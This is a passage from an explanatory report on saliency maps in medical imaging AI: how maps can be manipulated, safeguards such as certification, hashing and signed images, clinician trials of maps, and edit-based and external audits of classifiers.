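| Map instability, larger photographs | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

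Blurring recovered some of the stability that adversarial training had lost, but by this measure the ordinary networks still had the steadiest maps. Two other blurring filters beat ordinary training on some of the collections. Under random noise, the networks with blurring did best. On the larger photographs, the share of wrong answers rose from 3.7% to 33.4%, an increase few hospitals would accept in exchange for steadier maps.

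Bhusal and colleagues tested the maps with random noise, which Ghorbani and colleagues had shown to be a much weaker test than deliberate manipulation.

The team also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring added. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of the students found the map from the network with blurring the easiest to understand. These ratings measure plausibility, and one student praised a map because it "better matches the object". In a separate test, which removed highly ranked pixels and tracked the loss of accuracy, the networks with blurring scored better than the ordinary ones in five of six comparisons, so the maps had probably not become less faithful.

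Adversarial training can itself make a classifier's saliency map sparse, so a sparse map is not evidence that the classifier has found the disease. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the score can change by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which is $5\varepsilon$ for a gradient of (3, −2, 0). Training against such attacks therefore pushes this sum down, and penalizing a sum of absolute values tends to set many of the values to zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this argument for two-layer networks in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*.

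#### A variant of Grad-CAM for changed models

Robust training does not protect against a dishonest developer, because the developer controls the training. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) changes the attribution method instead. Grad-CAM explains the raw score of one class, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores. Suppose the raw scores are 3 for pneumonia and 1 for normal. A manipulator could add the brightness of the film's border to both. The gap would still be 2, so the probabilities would not change, but a map of the pneumonia score would highlight the border. DiffGradCAM maps the gap between the chosen class's score and the average of the others, so the border's brightness cancels out.

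The team retrained four photograph classifiers so that their maps moved towards the edges of the picture, and found that DiffGradCAM resisted this manipulation better than Grad-CAM. On unmanipulated networks, the two methods gave much the same maps. But the manipulation targeted ordinary class activation maps, and a seller who expects DiffGradCAM could target the gap between class scores instead. In the three-pixel model, a large term that cancels on real images hides the model's reliance on a hospital tag. That term would remain in the gap if the seller added it to the pneumonia score alone.

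### What a certificate guarantees

A certified map comes with a mathematical guarantee that changing the image by up to a stated amount cannot alter a stated property of the map. Researchers measure the size of the change by squaring the difference in each brightness value, adding the squares and taking the square root.

Methods differ in which property of the map they guarantee. Levine and colleagues guarantee that at least a certain number of the most important pixels will stay among the most important after a limited change to the image. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) guarantees a minimum similarity between the whole map before and after the change. Its method can also take a tolerated difference between the maps and calculate the largest image change guaranteed to keep them within it.

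Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately, and their procedure works with any attribution method:

1. Make 100 copies of the image with different random noise and compute a map for each.
2. In every map, mark the top $K$ percent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if it almost always gets the same mark, and otherwise give no guarantee for it.

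The certified size of change, or radius, is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise, and $\tau$ is the threshold that the probability of the pixel's mark must exceed. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that threshold into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. The researchers used $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, for which $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ is 0.674, so the radius is about 0.10. Because they estimated the probability from 100 copies, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

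More noise gives a larger radius but makes most maps less stable, so fewer pixels qualify. Levine and colleagues faced a related problem with SmoothGrad. With 50 noisy copies of a photograph, the margin for sampling error was so wide that the method could guarantee the order of two pixels only if they differed by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies, the margin was manageable, but the certificates were still too weak to be useful. The certificates improved only when the researchers reduced each noisy map to ones and zeros before averaging.

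#### How small the certified changes are

A radius of 0.10 covers only very small changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one level in an ordinary image file is 1/255, so changing 650 of a photograph's 150,528 values by one level each reaches that limit. Levine and colleagues certified changes of up to 0.03, which allows one-level changes to only 58 values.

An attacker who changed every value by two levels, the limit in Repetto and colleagues' experiments, would make a change of about 3, which is 30 times the certified radius of 0.10 but still hard to see. The certificate would not apply to such an image, although the map might not change.

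#### Stable maps that explain nothing

Anani and colleagues certified maps from 12 attribution methods on 100 photographs, using five networks. When the methods attributed the score directly to the pixels, RISE had the most certified pixels and LRP came second. RISE, which is related to occlusion, hides many random parts of the image and averages the effects. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels.

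The researchers also applied the methods to each network's last spatial layer. In one network, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation now had very high certification rates because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. When the researchers arranged four photographs in a square and asked for a map of one class, these maps picked out the right photograph no better than chance. The average outline of collapsed lungs that Arun and colleagues used for comparison would do even better on certification, because it ignores the patient's X-ray and so would stay the same however the X-ray was changed.

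A certificate also applies only to the smoothed map, so a vendor that certifies a smoothed map but displays an ordinary one gives users no guarantee about the map they see. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of certified classifiers, describes the same restriction for predictions, where the certificate applies only to a smoothed classifier that averages over noisy inputs. A map's certificate also doesn't protect against changes to the model, so a changed model can have certified maps that mislead.

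This work has yet to reach medical products. A 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey still lists certifiable attribution as an open direction. *CalCErt* (2026), which certifies the confidence of medical image classifiers, describes recent medical work on certifying outlines drawn by software and on making predictions robust to noise, but none on saliency maps.

### Looking for signs of manipulation

An auditor can compute several maps of the same image and check whether they disagree. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) proposes averaging several methods, on the hypothesis that a change aimed at one will work poorly on the others. The paper also considers an adaptive attacker, who knows the exact methods and proportions in the mixture and attacks the average.

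Disagreement between saliency methods is an unreliable sign of manipulation, because unmanipulated models often have conflicting maps too, and one of Heo and colleagues' manipulated networks produced misleading maps with three methods at once. Disagreement is a good reason to edit the image and test the model further, but agreement doesn't rule out manipulation.

#### Adding noise to the scan

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a detector that adds a little random noise to a scan and runs the classifier again. The prediction for an ordinary scan should barely change. A deliberate alteration usually depends on an exact pattern of tiny changes, which the noise disrupts, so the prediction tends to shift back towards the original class. The detector flags the scan if the prediction shifts by more than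 twice the standard deviation seen with unaltered scans.

On chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, the test detected 94.8% of altered images on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of unaltered ones. Even at this false-alarm rate, most alarms would be false when attacks are rare. If 10 of 100,000 scans were altered, the test would flag about 3,000 unaltered scans and nine or ten altered ones.

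The test also looks for changes in the decision rather than in the map. All of the altered images were meant to cause a false decision, which the noise could undo. When someone manipulates only the map, the decision is already correct, so the test may have nothing to detect. An auditor could instead compare the maps before and after adding noise. But noise also changes many maps that haven't been manipulated, so the auditor would first have to measure how much it changes the maps of unaltered scans.

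The researchers used four standard attacks that were not designed to evade the noise test. An adaptive attacker would look for a change that survives the noise, so the detection rate would probably fall below 94.8%.

#### Checking the predictions

Hospitals already check whether a product's predictions are accurate and its confidence is well calibrated. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that such checks can completely miss a changed model. The proof resembles the three-pixel model. A compromised model gives a large weight to an input feature that is zero in every test case, so any check that uses only the test data and the model's answers will flag it exactly as often as an unaltered model. The compromised model starts to make mistakes once that feature is nonzero in real use.

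This rules out every check of this kind, including those nobody has tried. The researchers also show that the problem persists when the hidden feature varies slightly in the test data. The models' predictions then differ a little, but in the experiment one standard reliability measure differed by less than 0.005 while the difference between the explanations remained large.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that the auditor needs access to the inside of the model, which is right under the theorem's assumptions. But the theorem only covers checks on ordinary test data. An auditor who thinks to edit an image so that it contains the hidden feature can expose the difference from the model's answers alone.

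One check compares the model's sensitivity to each feature with a reference profile. A hospital that buys a finished product has no version it knows to be unmanipulated to use as a reference. But it can record the profile of the version it audited and compare later versions with it.

### Controlling the files and the software

Some manipulation is easier to prevent with record-keeping than with mathematics. For products closed to outsiders, Shakhovska and colleagues suggest arrangements such as third-party evaluation, depositing the weights with a trusted party (weight escrow), and attested inference, in which the system provides evidence of which model produced an answer.

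A simpler step is to record a hash of the weights. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. The auditor records the hash during the audit, and the hospital computes it again from the installed product. If the two match, the hospital is using the weights that the auditor examined. The auditor should also record a hash of the software that resizes and rescales the images, because a change there can alter both the decision and the map. When the company retrains its model, the hash of the weights changes and the old audit no longer applies.

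A hash can match even if the company altered the model before the audit, because the hospital will then have an exact copy of the altered model. The company must also let someone read the installed weights, or supply trustworthy evidence of them, because a code that the product displays on its own screen proves little.

A scanner or archive can attach a digital signature to each image. The signature is a code made with a secret key, and it lets others check whether the file has changed since it was signed. This matters because, according to Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, more than 90% of healthcare institutions use digital image archives, and many of these lack modern security features. The scanner or archive should sign the image as early as possible, because the signature can't be used to detect earlier changes. Even harmless compression breaks a signature, so the hospital needs to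 keep the signed original and record every later conversion. The check is reliable only if the key stays secret and the signature method is sound.

Digital signatures detect any change to a file, even one too small to see, and knowing how the classifier works doesn't help an attacker evade them. For a hospital worried about intruders, they are a better investment than a statistical test for altered scans.

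Finally, auditors should compute the maps themselves, with attribution software that the vendor did not supply. They use the weights whose hash they recorded, a signed scan and the settings they wrote down in advance. They can then compare the result with the map on the vendor's screen. Small differences may come from rounding or different library versions, so auditors should decide beforehand how much difference to accept. If the vendor won't release the weights, auditors can still compute occlusion or RISE maps, which need only the model's outputs for edited images.

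This is the most direct protection against a false display, but correct software will still compute a misleading map if someone has changed the model or the image.

The table compares the safeguards against all three threats.

| Safeguard | Changed image | Changed model | Changed display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed map | Makes the map harder to move | Sometimes makes false maps costlier, but fails on the three-pixel model | No protection |
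| Robust training | Can make the map harder to move, sometimes at a high cost in accuracy | No protection if the developer is dishonest | No protection |
| Certified map | Guarantees stability for very small changes | No protection | No protection |
| Comparing several methods | May reveal a change aimed at one method | May reveal a change aimed at one method | Helps only if the auditor computes the maps |
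| Adding noise and rechecking the decision | Detects many changed decisions, but may miss a moved map | No protection | No protection |
| Checking predictions on ordinary test data | Misses a change that moves only the map | Misses a change that leaves those predictions alone | No protection |
| Hash of the weights | No protection | Reveals changes made after the audit | No protection |
| Signed image files | Reveal changes made after signing | No protection | No protection |
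| Map recomputed by the auditor | No protection without a trusted scan | No protection by itself | Reveals a false display |

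## What clinicians do with the maps

Signed files and recomputed maps can guard against manipulation, but even an unmanipulated saliency map protects a patient only if the clinician who sees it notices a bad decision and overrules it. Regulators have counted on clinicians to do this. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Several experiments have tested whether seeing a map makes clinicians reject bad advice more often, and the stronger experiments mostly found that it does not.

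### Maps that highlighted the bones

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the most direct test, a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. In it, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states each worked through up to nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and the clinician judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. Accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of assessments, according to The Hospitalist, a news magazine for hospital physicians.

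Clinicians had a baseline accuracy of 73.0% on two cases shown without AI input. Six other cases came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

One of the biased models gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density.

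The table shows how far accuracy moved from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions shown | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions cut clinicians' accuracy from about 73% to about 62%, or to about 64% when clinicians also saw the maps. The 2.3-point difference between the two groups was not significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have helped modestly, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have recovered less than two-thirds of the loss. If clinicians had recognised the bad predictions and ignored them, their accuracy would have stayed near 73%.

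In an example that the University of Michigan published, the saliency map highlights the collarbones, ribs and spine of a patient who did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia. The map was faithful to the model but visibly implausible as evidence of pneumonia, and this made little difference to the clinicians who had to act on it.

The maps may not have made good advice more useful either, since the two intervals for the standard model overlap heavily. The trial used written cases rather than real patients, and its participants were not radiologists, who might read both the X-ray and the map more critically.

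### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to grade 15 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The radiologists graded each breast separately, making 2,760 decisions in total. The software suggested a grade for each breast. Participants believed these suggestions came from a real AI system, but the researchers had chosen them and made 8 of the 30 wrong.

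The radiologists gave the correct grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Everyone saw the wrong suggestions on the same breasts, so harder images could explain some of this gap. But the radiologists' average errors also tended to match the suggestions in direction and size, which image difficulty alone does not easily explain. Psychologists call this over-reliance, or automation bias, in which people accept an automated answer without looking for evidence against it.

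In one part of the experiment, the first group of radiologists saw only the suggestions, the second could also open a heatmap, and the third could open a heatmap and a chart of case details such as the patient's age and the shape of the mass. The groups' errors did not differ significantly. The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one, usually before they looked at the suggestion, so ignoring the maps doesn't explain the result.

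A senior radiologist drew these heatmaps by hand around the area most likely to be diseased. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a plausible picture, but provides little evidence about any particular attribution method. Only some of the 92 participants were in the heatmap comparison, and more than half of the full group read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

### What the map adds to the prediction

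In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues used real maps and measured their effect separately from the effect of the prediction. They recruited 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to classify brain tumours on MRI as glioblastomas or lower-grade tumours. Each surgeon was asked to read 25 scans, and 29 surgeons finished. For every scan, the surgeon first gave an unaided answer, then saw the model's prediction and could revise the answer, and finally saw a SmoothGrad map and could revise the answer again. The team had picked SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it scored best in their faithfulness tests.

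The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction, a significant improvement. Adding the saliency map raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant. The model alone scored 88.0%, about the same as the surgeons with its help. The surgeons changed their answers only when they disagreed with the model, and their decisions moved closer to the model's.

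The model was wrong on 3 of the 25 scans. If the maps had helped the surgeons recognise those errors, their accuracy could have risen well above 88%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no reasons or clinical descriptions that would help a doctor tell a wrong prediction from a right one. However, the surgeons saw each map only after answering twice, and it might have influenced them more if they had seen it earlier.

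Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 40 qualified radiographers (the staff who take X-rays) and 54 students to judge whether X-rays of arms and hands were normal or abnormal. On abnormal examinations, average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after participants saw a Grad-CAM map, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the model's diagnosis and its confidence. Both changes were significant. Across all examinations, the map hardly affected accuracy. Students changed their minds after seeing a map more often than qualified staff did (23.5% against 14.3%).

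These results are a reason for caution, but they don't measure ordinary practice. The model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, each participant received only three examinations, and almost half of the participants used a phone. The stated diagnosis also came after participants had seen every image in the examination, and seeing them all may have helped by itself.

### The review, and a result it misreports

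Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, collected 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of imaging software, 37 of which used attribution methods. The review includes the neurosurgeons but leaves out the 92 radiologists because their heatmaps were hand-drawn. It concludes that attribution maps often improve clinicians' opinion of a system but rarely improve their measured performance in well-controlled studies.

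In several of the review's studies, showing clinicians maps did not improve their accuracy. Sixteen orthopaedists diagnosed no more accurately when coloured maps accompanied a model's predictions. Twenty-eight clinicians assessing breast cancer cases were less accurate with more detailed explanations, including maps of the tumour's location, than with the simplest version of the software. But the evidence as a whole is weak. About two-thirds of the studies (33 of 51) involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

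In *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) surveyed 45 emergency physicians in California about 202 chest X-rays during real shifts. In 41 responses (20%), the physician said the coloured overlay had contributed to a medical decision. Six of those 41 mentioned the final diagnosis and 12 the treatment plan. Several physicians said they had ordered COVID-19 tests because of the overlay, and some of these tests were positive. Ud Din and colleagues give this study particular weight and report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing Grad-CAM maps, but the original paper does not support this.

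The overlay's colours showed a network's estimate of the probability of pneumonia at each pixel. They were the prediction itself rather than an explanation of it, so the overlay was not a Grad-CAM map either. The survey by Carlile and colleagues shows that busy physicians will use a coloured picture. It can't show whether the picture led them to better decisions, because the study did not measure accuracy and had no comparison group.

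### Studies that found gains

Some experiments did report better diagnosis. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists at one institute classified 200 cropped mammogram images as benign or malignant. The review also lists a study in which nine clinicians read CT scans of brain haemorrhages, and one that used Grad-CAM in grading narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound and found a significant improvement across three centres. In another, 16 clinicians were more accurate with maps built from a network's simpler features, in conventional colours, than with maps built from its more abstract features. The design of a map may therefore matter, so poor results with one kind of map do not necessarily apply to others.

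The mammogram and haemorrhage studies compared readers' performance before and after they received help from software. Both studies had so few readers that one person's improvement can noticeably shift the average, and readers may improve just from looking at an image a second time. When readers see the prediction and the map together, a before-and-after comparison also can't separate the map's effect from the prediction's.

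A study that recorded only the neurosurgeons' first and last answers would have found a gain of 6.0 points from "explainable AI", although 5.2 of those points came before anyone saw a map. Ud Din and colleagues list this rise, from 82.5% to 88.5%, among their positive results for decision-making. Their count of 23 positive studies out of 34 therefore doesn't show that the explanation helped in all 23.

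According to the review, explanations that make the clinician compare alternatives are more promising. In one study, 16 readers who saw similar past cases improved from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the largest experiment of this kind, the 118 participants preferred images altered to change the model's decision over LIME and LRP maps, but they were not medical experts.

### Why clinicians like maps that do not help them

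Clinicians' opinions of explanations are mostly favourable. In the review, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it, and 20 of the 22 that measured usefulness found a benefit. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice, and two of those found that they did. These figures cover all types of explanation, but surveys of maps alone can be just as favourable. In one study, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM high ratings for clarity and trust. Exceptions include ten radiologists who rated maps of prostate scans poorly because the highlighted areas were inaccurate.

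Part of the gap comes from how often the model is right. The neurosurgeons' model was correct on 22 of 25 scans, and a sensible map beside a correct prediction can feel helpful without changing any decision. A map is useful mainly when it helps a clinician catch one of the few errors, but its appearance may be a poor guide to whether the prediction is wrong. Jin and colleagues asked the surgeons to rate from 0 to 10 how well each map agreed with their own judgment, and published four examples. The map for one correct prediction averaged 3.13, while the map for a prediction counted as wrong averaged 6.65. The team chose these examples to illustrate such mismatches, and it questions the reference diagnosis for the second scan, so the examples show only that mismatches can happen.

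An odd map is also ambiguous. A clinician who sees colour on a collarbone might blame the model or the map. Blaming the map is understandable, because maps often miss a disease that the model detected, but it leaves the model's wrong prediction uncorrected. This may have happened in the Michigan trial, though its accuracy figures can't confirm it. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

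In one of the reviewed studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a system's outputs. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, directly compared physicians' opinions with their behaviour. They asked 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for a mannequin patient. An AI system then recommended doses, some unsafe, alongside four explanations. None of the explanations was an image map; one, for instance, listed the most important patient data.

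The physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. They fixated on each explanation about 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, a difference the study was too small to distinguish from chance. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of individual explanations were unrelated to how much they looked at them.

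Clinicians can still catch bad advice by other means. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, found that physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, though not every time. Their attention to the explanations did not differ between the two. They probably compared the recommended dose with what they knew about the patient. A radiologist can similarly check advice against the scan, and some explanations may encourage this. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that readers of chest X-rays returned to the image more when they could verify the explanation against it. Looking again is sensible, but only a test of diagnostic accuracy can show whether it helps.

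High ratings do make people more willing to adopt a product. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten specialists from eight British institutions used a simulated AI system to judge how far lung cancer had spread. All three kinds of explanation made them more willing to adopt the system than they were without explanations. Because the AI was simulated, their willingness could not have reflected what a real model had learned.

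### What this implies for manipulated maps

None of these experiments gave clinicians a map that someone had manipulated to hide a fault, so the consequences for manipulation are inference.

If a company altered the Michigan model so that its maps highlighted the lungs instead of the bones, clinicians would lose the warning that the unaltered maps gave. That warning had helped little, recovering only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and possibly none. The altered maps might do further harm by making wrong predictions more convincing. The mammogram experiment offers weak evidence against this, because sensible-looking, hand-drawn heatmaps did not significantly increase radiologists' errors.

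Altering an image so that the map moves but the prediction stays correct might harm the diagnosis less, since clinicians tend to follow the prediction. The risk is greater when they see the map first. The radiologists usually opened the map first, and the radiographers' accuracy on abnormal X-rays fell when they had seen only the map. The risk is also greater when the location shown on the map guides treatment, as with a biopsy.

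Clinicians are unlikely to report the manipulation in either case. Many accepted predictions whose maps highlighted irrelevant bones, and the two radiologists in Zhang and colleagues' test could not reliably pick out altered X-rays. Even developers with time to investigate often miss a shortcut they do not already suspect. A hospital should therefore not treat a lack of complaints from clinicians as a sign that the maps are sound.

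Manipulated maps may have more influence on purchasing, where the seller needs a favourable opinion. If a hospital asks its radiologists whether a product's maps look right, it tests only whether the maps are plausible. The hospital would learn more from a trial that used deliberately wrong predictions and compared clinicians who saw the maps with clinicians who saw only the predictions.

The Michigan design could also test manipulation if one more group saw the biased predictions with maps altered to highlight the lungs. If this group did worse than clinicians who saw no maps, the false reassurance would itself endanger patients. Otherwise, the main harm of a manipulated map would be helping to get a bad model approved or bought.

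## Evidence that does not depend on the map, and the written audit

Saliency maps seldom lead clinicians to reject a bad model, so a hospital should look for faults before buying one. A map can suggest what to test, but the tests need only the model's predictions on edited images and on X-rays from new hospitals, different scanners and different patient groups.

### Removing and inserting the cue

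An edit test starts with a specific suspicion, for instance that the word PORTABLE on a film raises the pneumonia score. The auditor then follows four steps:

1. Collect many X-rays with the cue and many without it.
2. Remove the cue from the first group, filling the gap to match its surroundings, and insert it into the second.
3. Make a control copy of every X-ray, with an edit of the same size somewhere else outside the lungs.
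4. Run the classifier on all the versions and compare its scores and decisions.

For removal, the average effect of the cue over $n$ images is

$$E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(f_c(x_k^{\text{control}})-f_c(x_k^{\text{removed}})\Big)$$

Suppose a film's raw score of 2.0 falls to 1.8 after the control edit and to 0.5 after the removal. Editing itself accounts for a drop of 0.2, and the cue for the other 1.3. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds, the cue multiplied the model's estimated odds of pneumonia by about 3.7. The auditor should also count how many decisions change, because even a large change in the score has little practical effect if few patients cross the threshold.

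Removing a cue may not change the classifier's output if the film also contains a substitute for that cue, but inserting the cue into a film that has neither can still raise the score. Even if none of 300 edits changes a decision, the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

The greatest weakness of edit tests, as of occlusion, is that they can produce inputs unlike the training data. Sarpong and Commey cite Hooker and colleagues' finding that a drop in performance that seems to confirm a map can be due entirely to the model doing worse on damaged images in general. Control edits measure some of this effect, but a grey square in a corner may affect the model differently from one beside the heart.

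The best solution is an edit that produces an ordinary image. Kirscher could test the corner-marker network on the original X-rays, which had no markers. Retraining the network on edited images would also make them familiar to it, but retraining takes a lot of computing and tests a new model instead of the audited one. Neither solution helps with a cue such as an enlarged heart, which auditors cannot cleanly remove from an X-ray. Image-generating software can draw an enlarged heart, but Sarpong and Commey point out that auditors must then validate the generator too.

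### Adding a disease to a real X-ray

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray. The researchers wanted to study models that report many diseases at once. Sick patients often have several conditions, so such a model may learn to treat any sign of illness as evidence for every disease.

The editor combines two existing programs without further training: RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from text, and a general-purpose image editor. The user supplies an X-ray and a short description, such as "right pleural effusion" (fluid around the right lung). The software adds noise to the X-ray, then removes the noise in steps guided by the description. This process preserves much of the patient's anatomy. A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls how much the image may change. The team chose 0.4 after a radiologist reviewed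 samples.

To check the edits, the researchers took 100 X-rays with no recorded disease and made eight versions of each, each showing a different disease. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 of the 800 edited images without knowing the descriptions. They judged 93% of the images realistic. For six of the diseases, they saw the intended disease in 89% (pneumonia) to 99% (hernia and lung mass) of the images. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema (visible in 76%) and lung nodules (70%).

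The researchers then ran four public models on normal X-rays from a Boston hospital and on copies with one added disease. To compare models with different scales, they converted each score to a percentile of that model's scores for the whole collection. All four models changed their scores for diseases that the team had not asked the editor to add. Ark+ changed least, but an added lung mass still raised its scores by 20 to 58 percentile points. Another model, ElixrB, raised its scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 points.

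Some of these rises may have been correct, because the readers saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show other diseases, and in 92% of those edited to show fluid in the lungs. Cooke and colleagues therefore also compared the models' predictions with how often the readers had seen each pair of diseases together.

The editing process could also have affected the scores directly. The team compared edited X-rays with unedited ones, and two of the models tended to report fluid in the lungs whichever disease the editor had added. The models could be relying on a shortcut, but subtle blurring from the editor might have had the same effect. Passing each normal X-ray through the editor with a description of healthy lungs would be a useful control. The reader study also had no real images for comparison, so the 93% may be optimistic. The researchers acknowledge that the edits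 may contain changes people can't see.

RoentMod is still useful to an auditor because it takes less than two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card and can test cues that cutting and pasting cannot. Its results are strongest for pairs of diseases that the readers rarely saw together. The auditor should have radiologists check a sample of its edits to the hospital's own films.

### Hospitals outside the training data

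For an external test, the auditor collects X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training data. The X-rays are consecutive because a hand-picked set may leave out difficult cases. Radiologists label them without seeing the model's output, and the auditor leaves the model and its decision threshold unchanged.

Cooke and colleagues' results show how to interpret such a test. They trained one model on NIH X-rays mixed with RoentMod images and compared it with public models on X-rays from four sources. The table gives the AUC for two findings.

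| Finding | Training images | NIH | Boston | Alicante, Spain | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | NIH only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | NIH and RoentMod | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | All four sources | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Pneumonia | NIH only | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Pneumonia | NIH and RoentMod | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
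| Pneumonia | All four sources | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The model trained only on NIH images barely beat chance at detecting pneumonia in Boston, with an AUC of 0.53. The model trained on all four sources, including Boston, reached only 0.56 there, so a shortcut may not fully explain the poor result. The labels are probably part of the problem. Software extracted them from written reports, and the researchers counted uncertain cases in Boston as healthy. Pneumonia appears on 19.8% of the Boston films and 0.9% of the NIH films, so the two labels may not mean the same thing.

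Adding RoentMod images to the training data improved every figure in the table, though usually by only a few points outside the NIH. Boston was not a fully external test for the model trained with these images, because RoentGen had learned from Boston X-rays. That model also tended to underestimate one disease when another was present, since each edited training image had only one added disease.

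Some shortcuts also work in new hospitals, so a harder test reverses the link between the cue and the disease. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and 90% of the sick patients are men while 90% of the healthy ones are women. A rule that calls every man sick and every woman healthy is right 90% of the time on the training data, 50% of the time on a test set where sex and disease are unrelated, and 10% of the time on a reversed set. A model that relies only on the disease should do about equally well on all three.

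In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) used this kind of reversal to compare ways of reducing shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on Stanford X-rays, with the patient's sex as the misleading cue. How much the models relied on shortcuts depended on how strongly the cue was linked to the disease in the training data. The best models were trained on rebalanced data with a method that separates information about the disease from information about the cue. An auditor can build a reversed test set without retraining anything, but only if the cue has been recorded and enough patients break the usual pattern.

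### Scanners and patient groups

The auditor can also divide the test results by scanner, department, sex or age, a step that Sarpong and Commey's advice on maps doesn't cover. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients. If every film from a machine carries the same cue, the cue cannot help the model rank patients within that machine's films. A model that has a much higher AUC on the pooled films than on each machine's films separately may therefore be recognising the machine, as in the pneumonia study of Zech and colleagues.

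*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes mammography models that learned features specific to one manufacturer's images and did worse on images from other manufacturers' equipment. For a model that detects collapsed lungs, the most useful comparison is between patients with and without a chest tube. The model might detect 95% of the cases with a tube but only 60% of those without.

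Such a gap suggests a shortcut but does not prove one. Patients with tubes may have larger collapses that are easier to detect, so the auditor should compare cases of similar size or erase the tube from some films. Small groups also make the estimates imprecise. If a model detects 16 of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%. With 160 of 200, it runs from 74% to 85%. An auditor who compares dozens of small groups will also find some large gaps by chance, so the plan should specify the main comparisons.

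### Models that are interpretable by design

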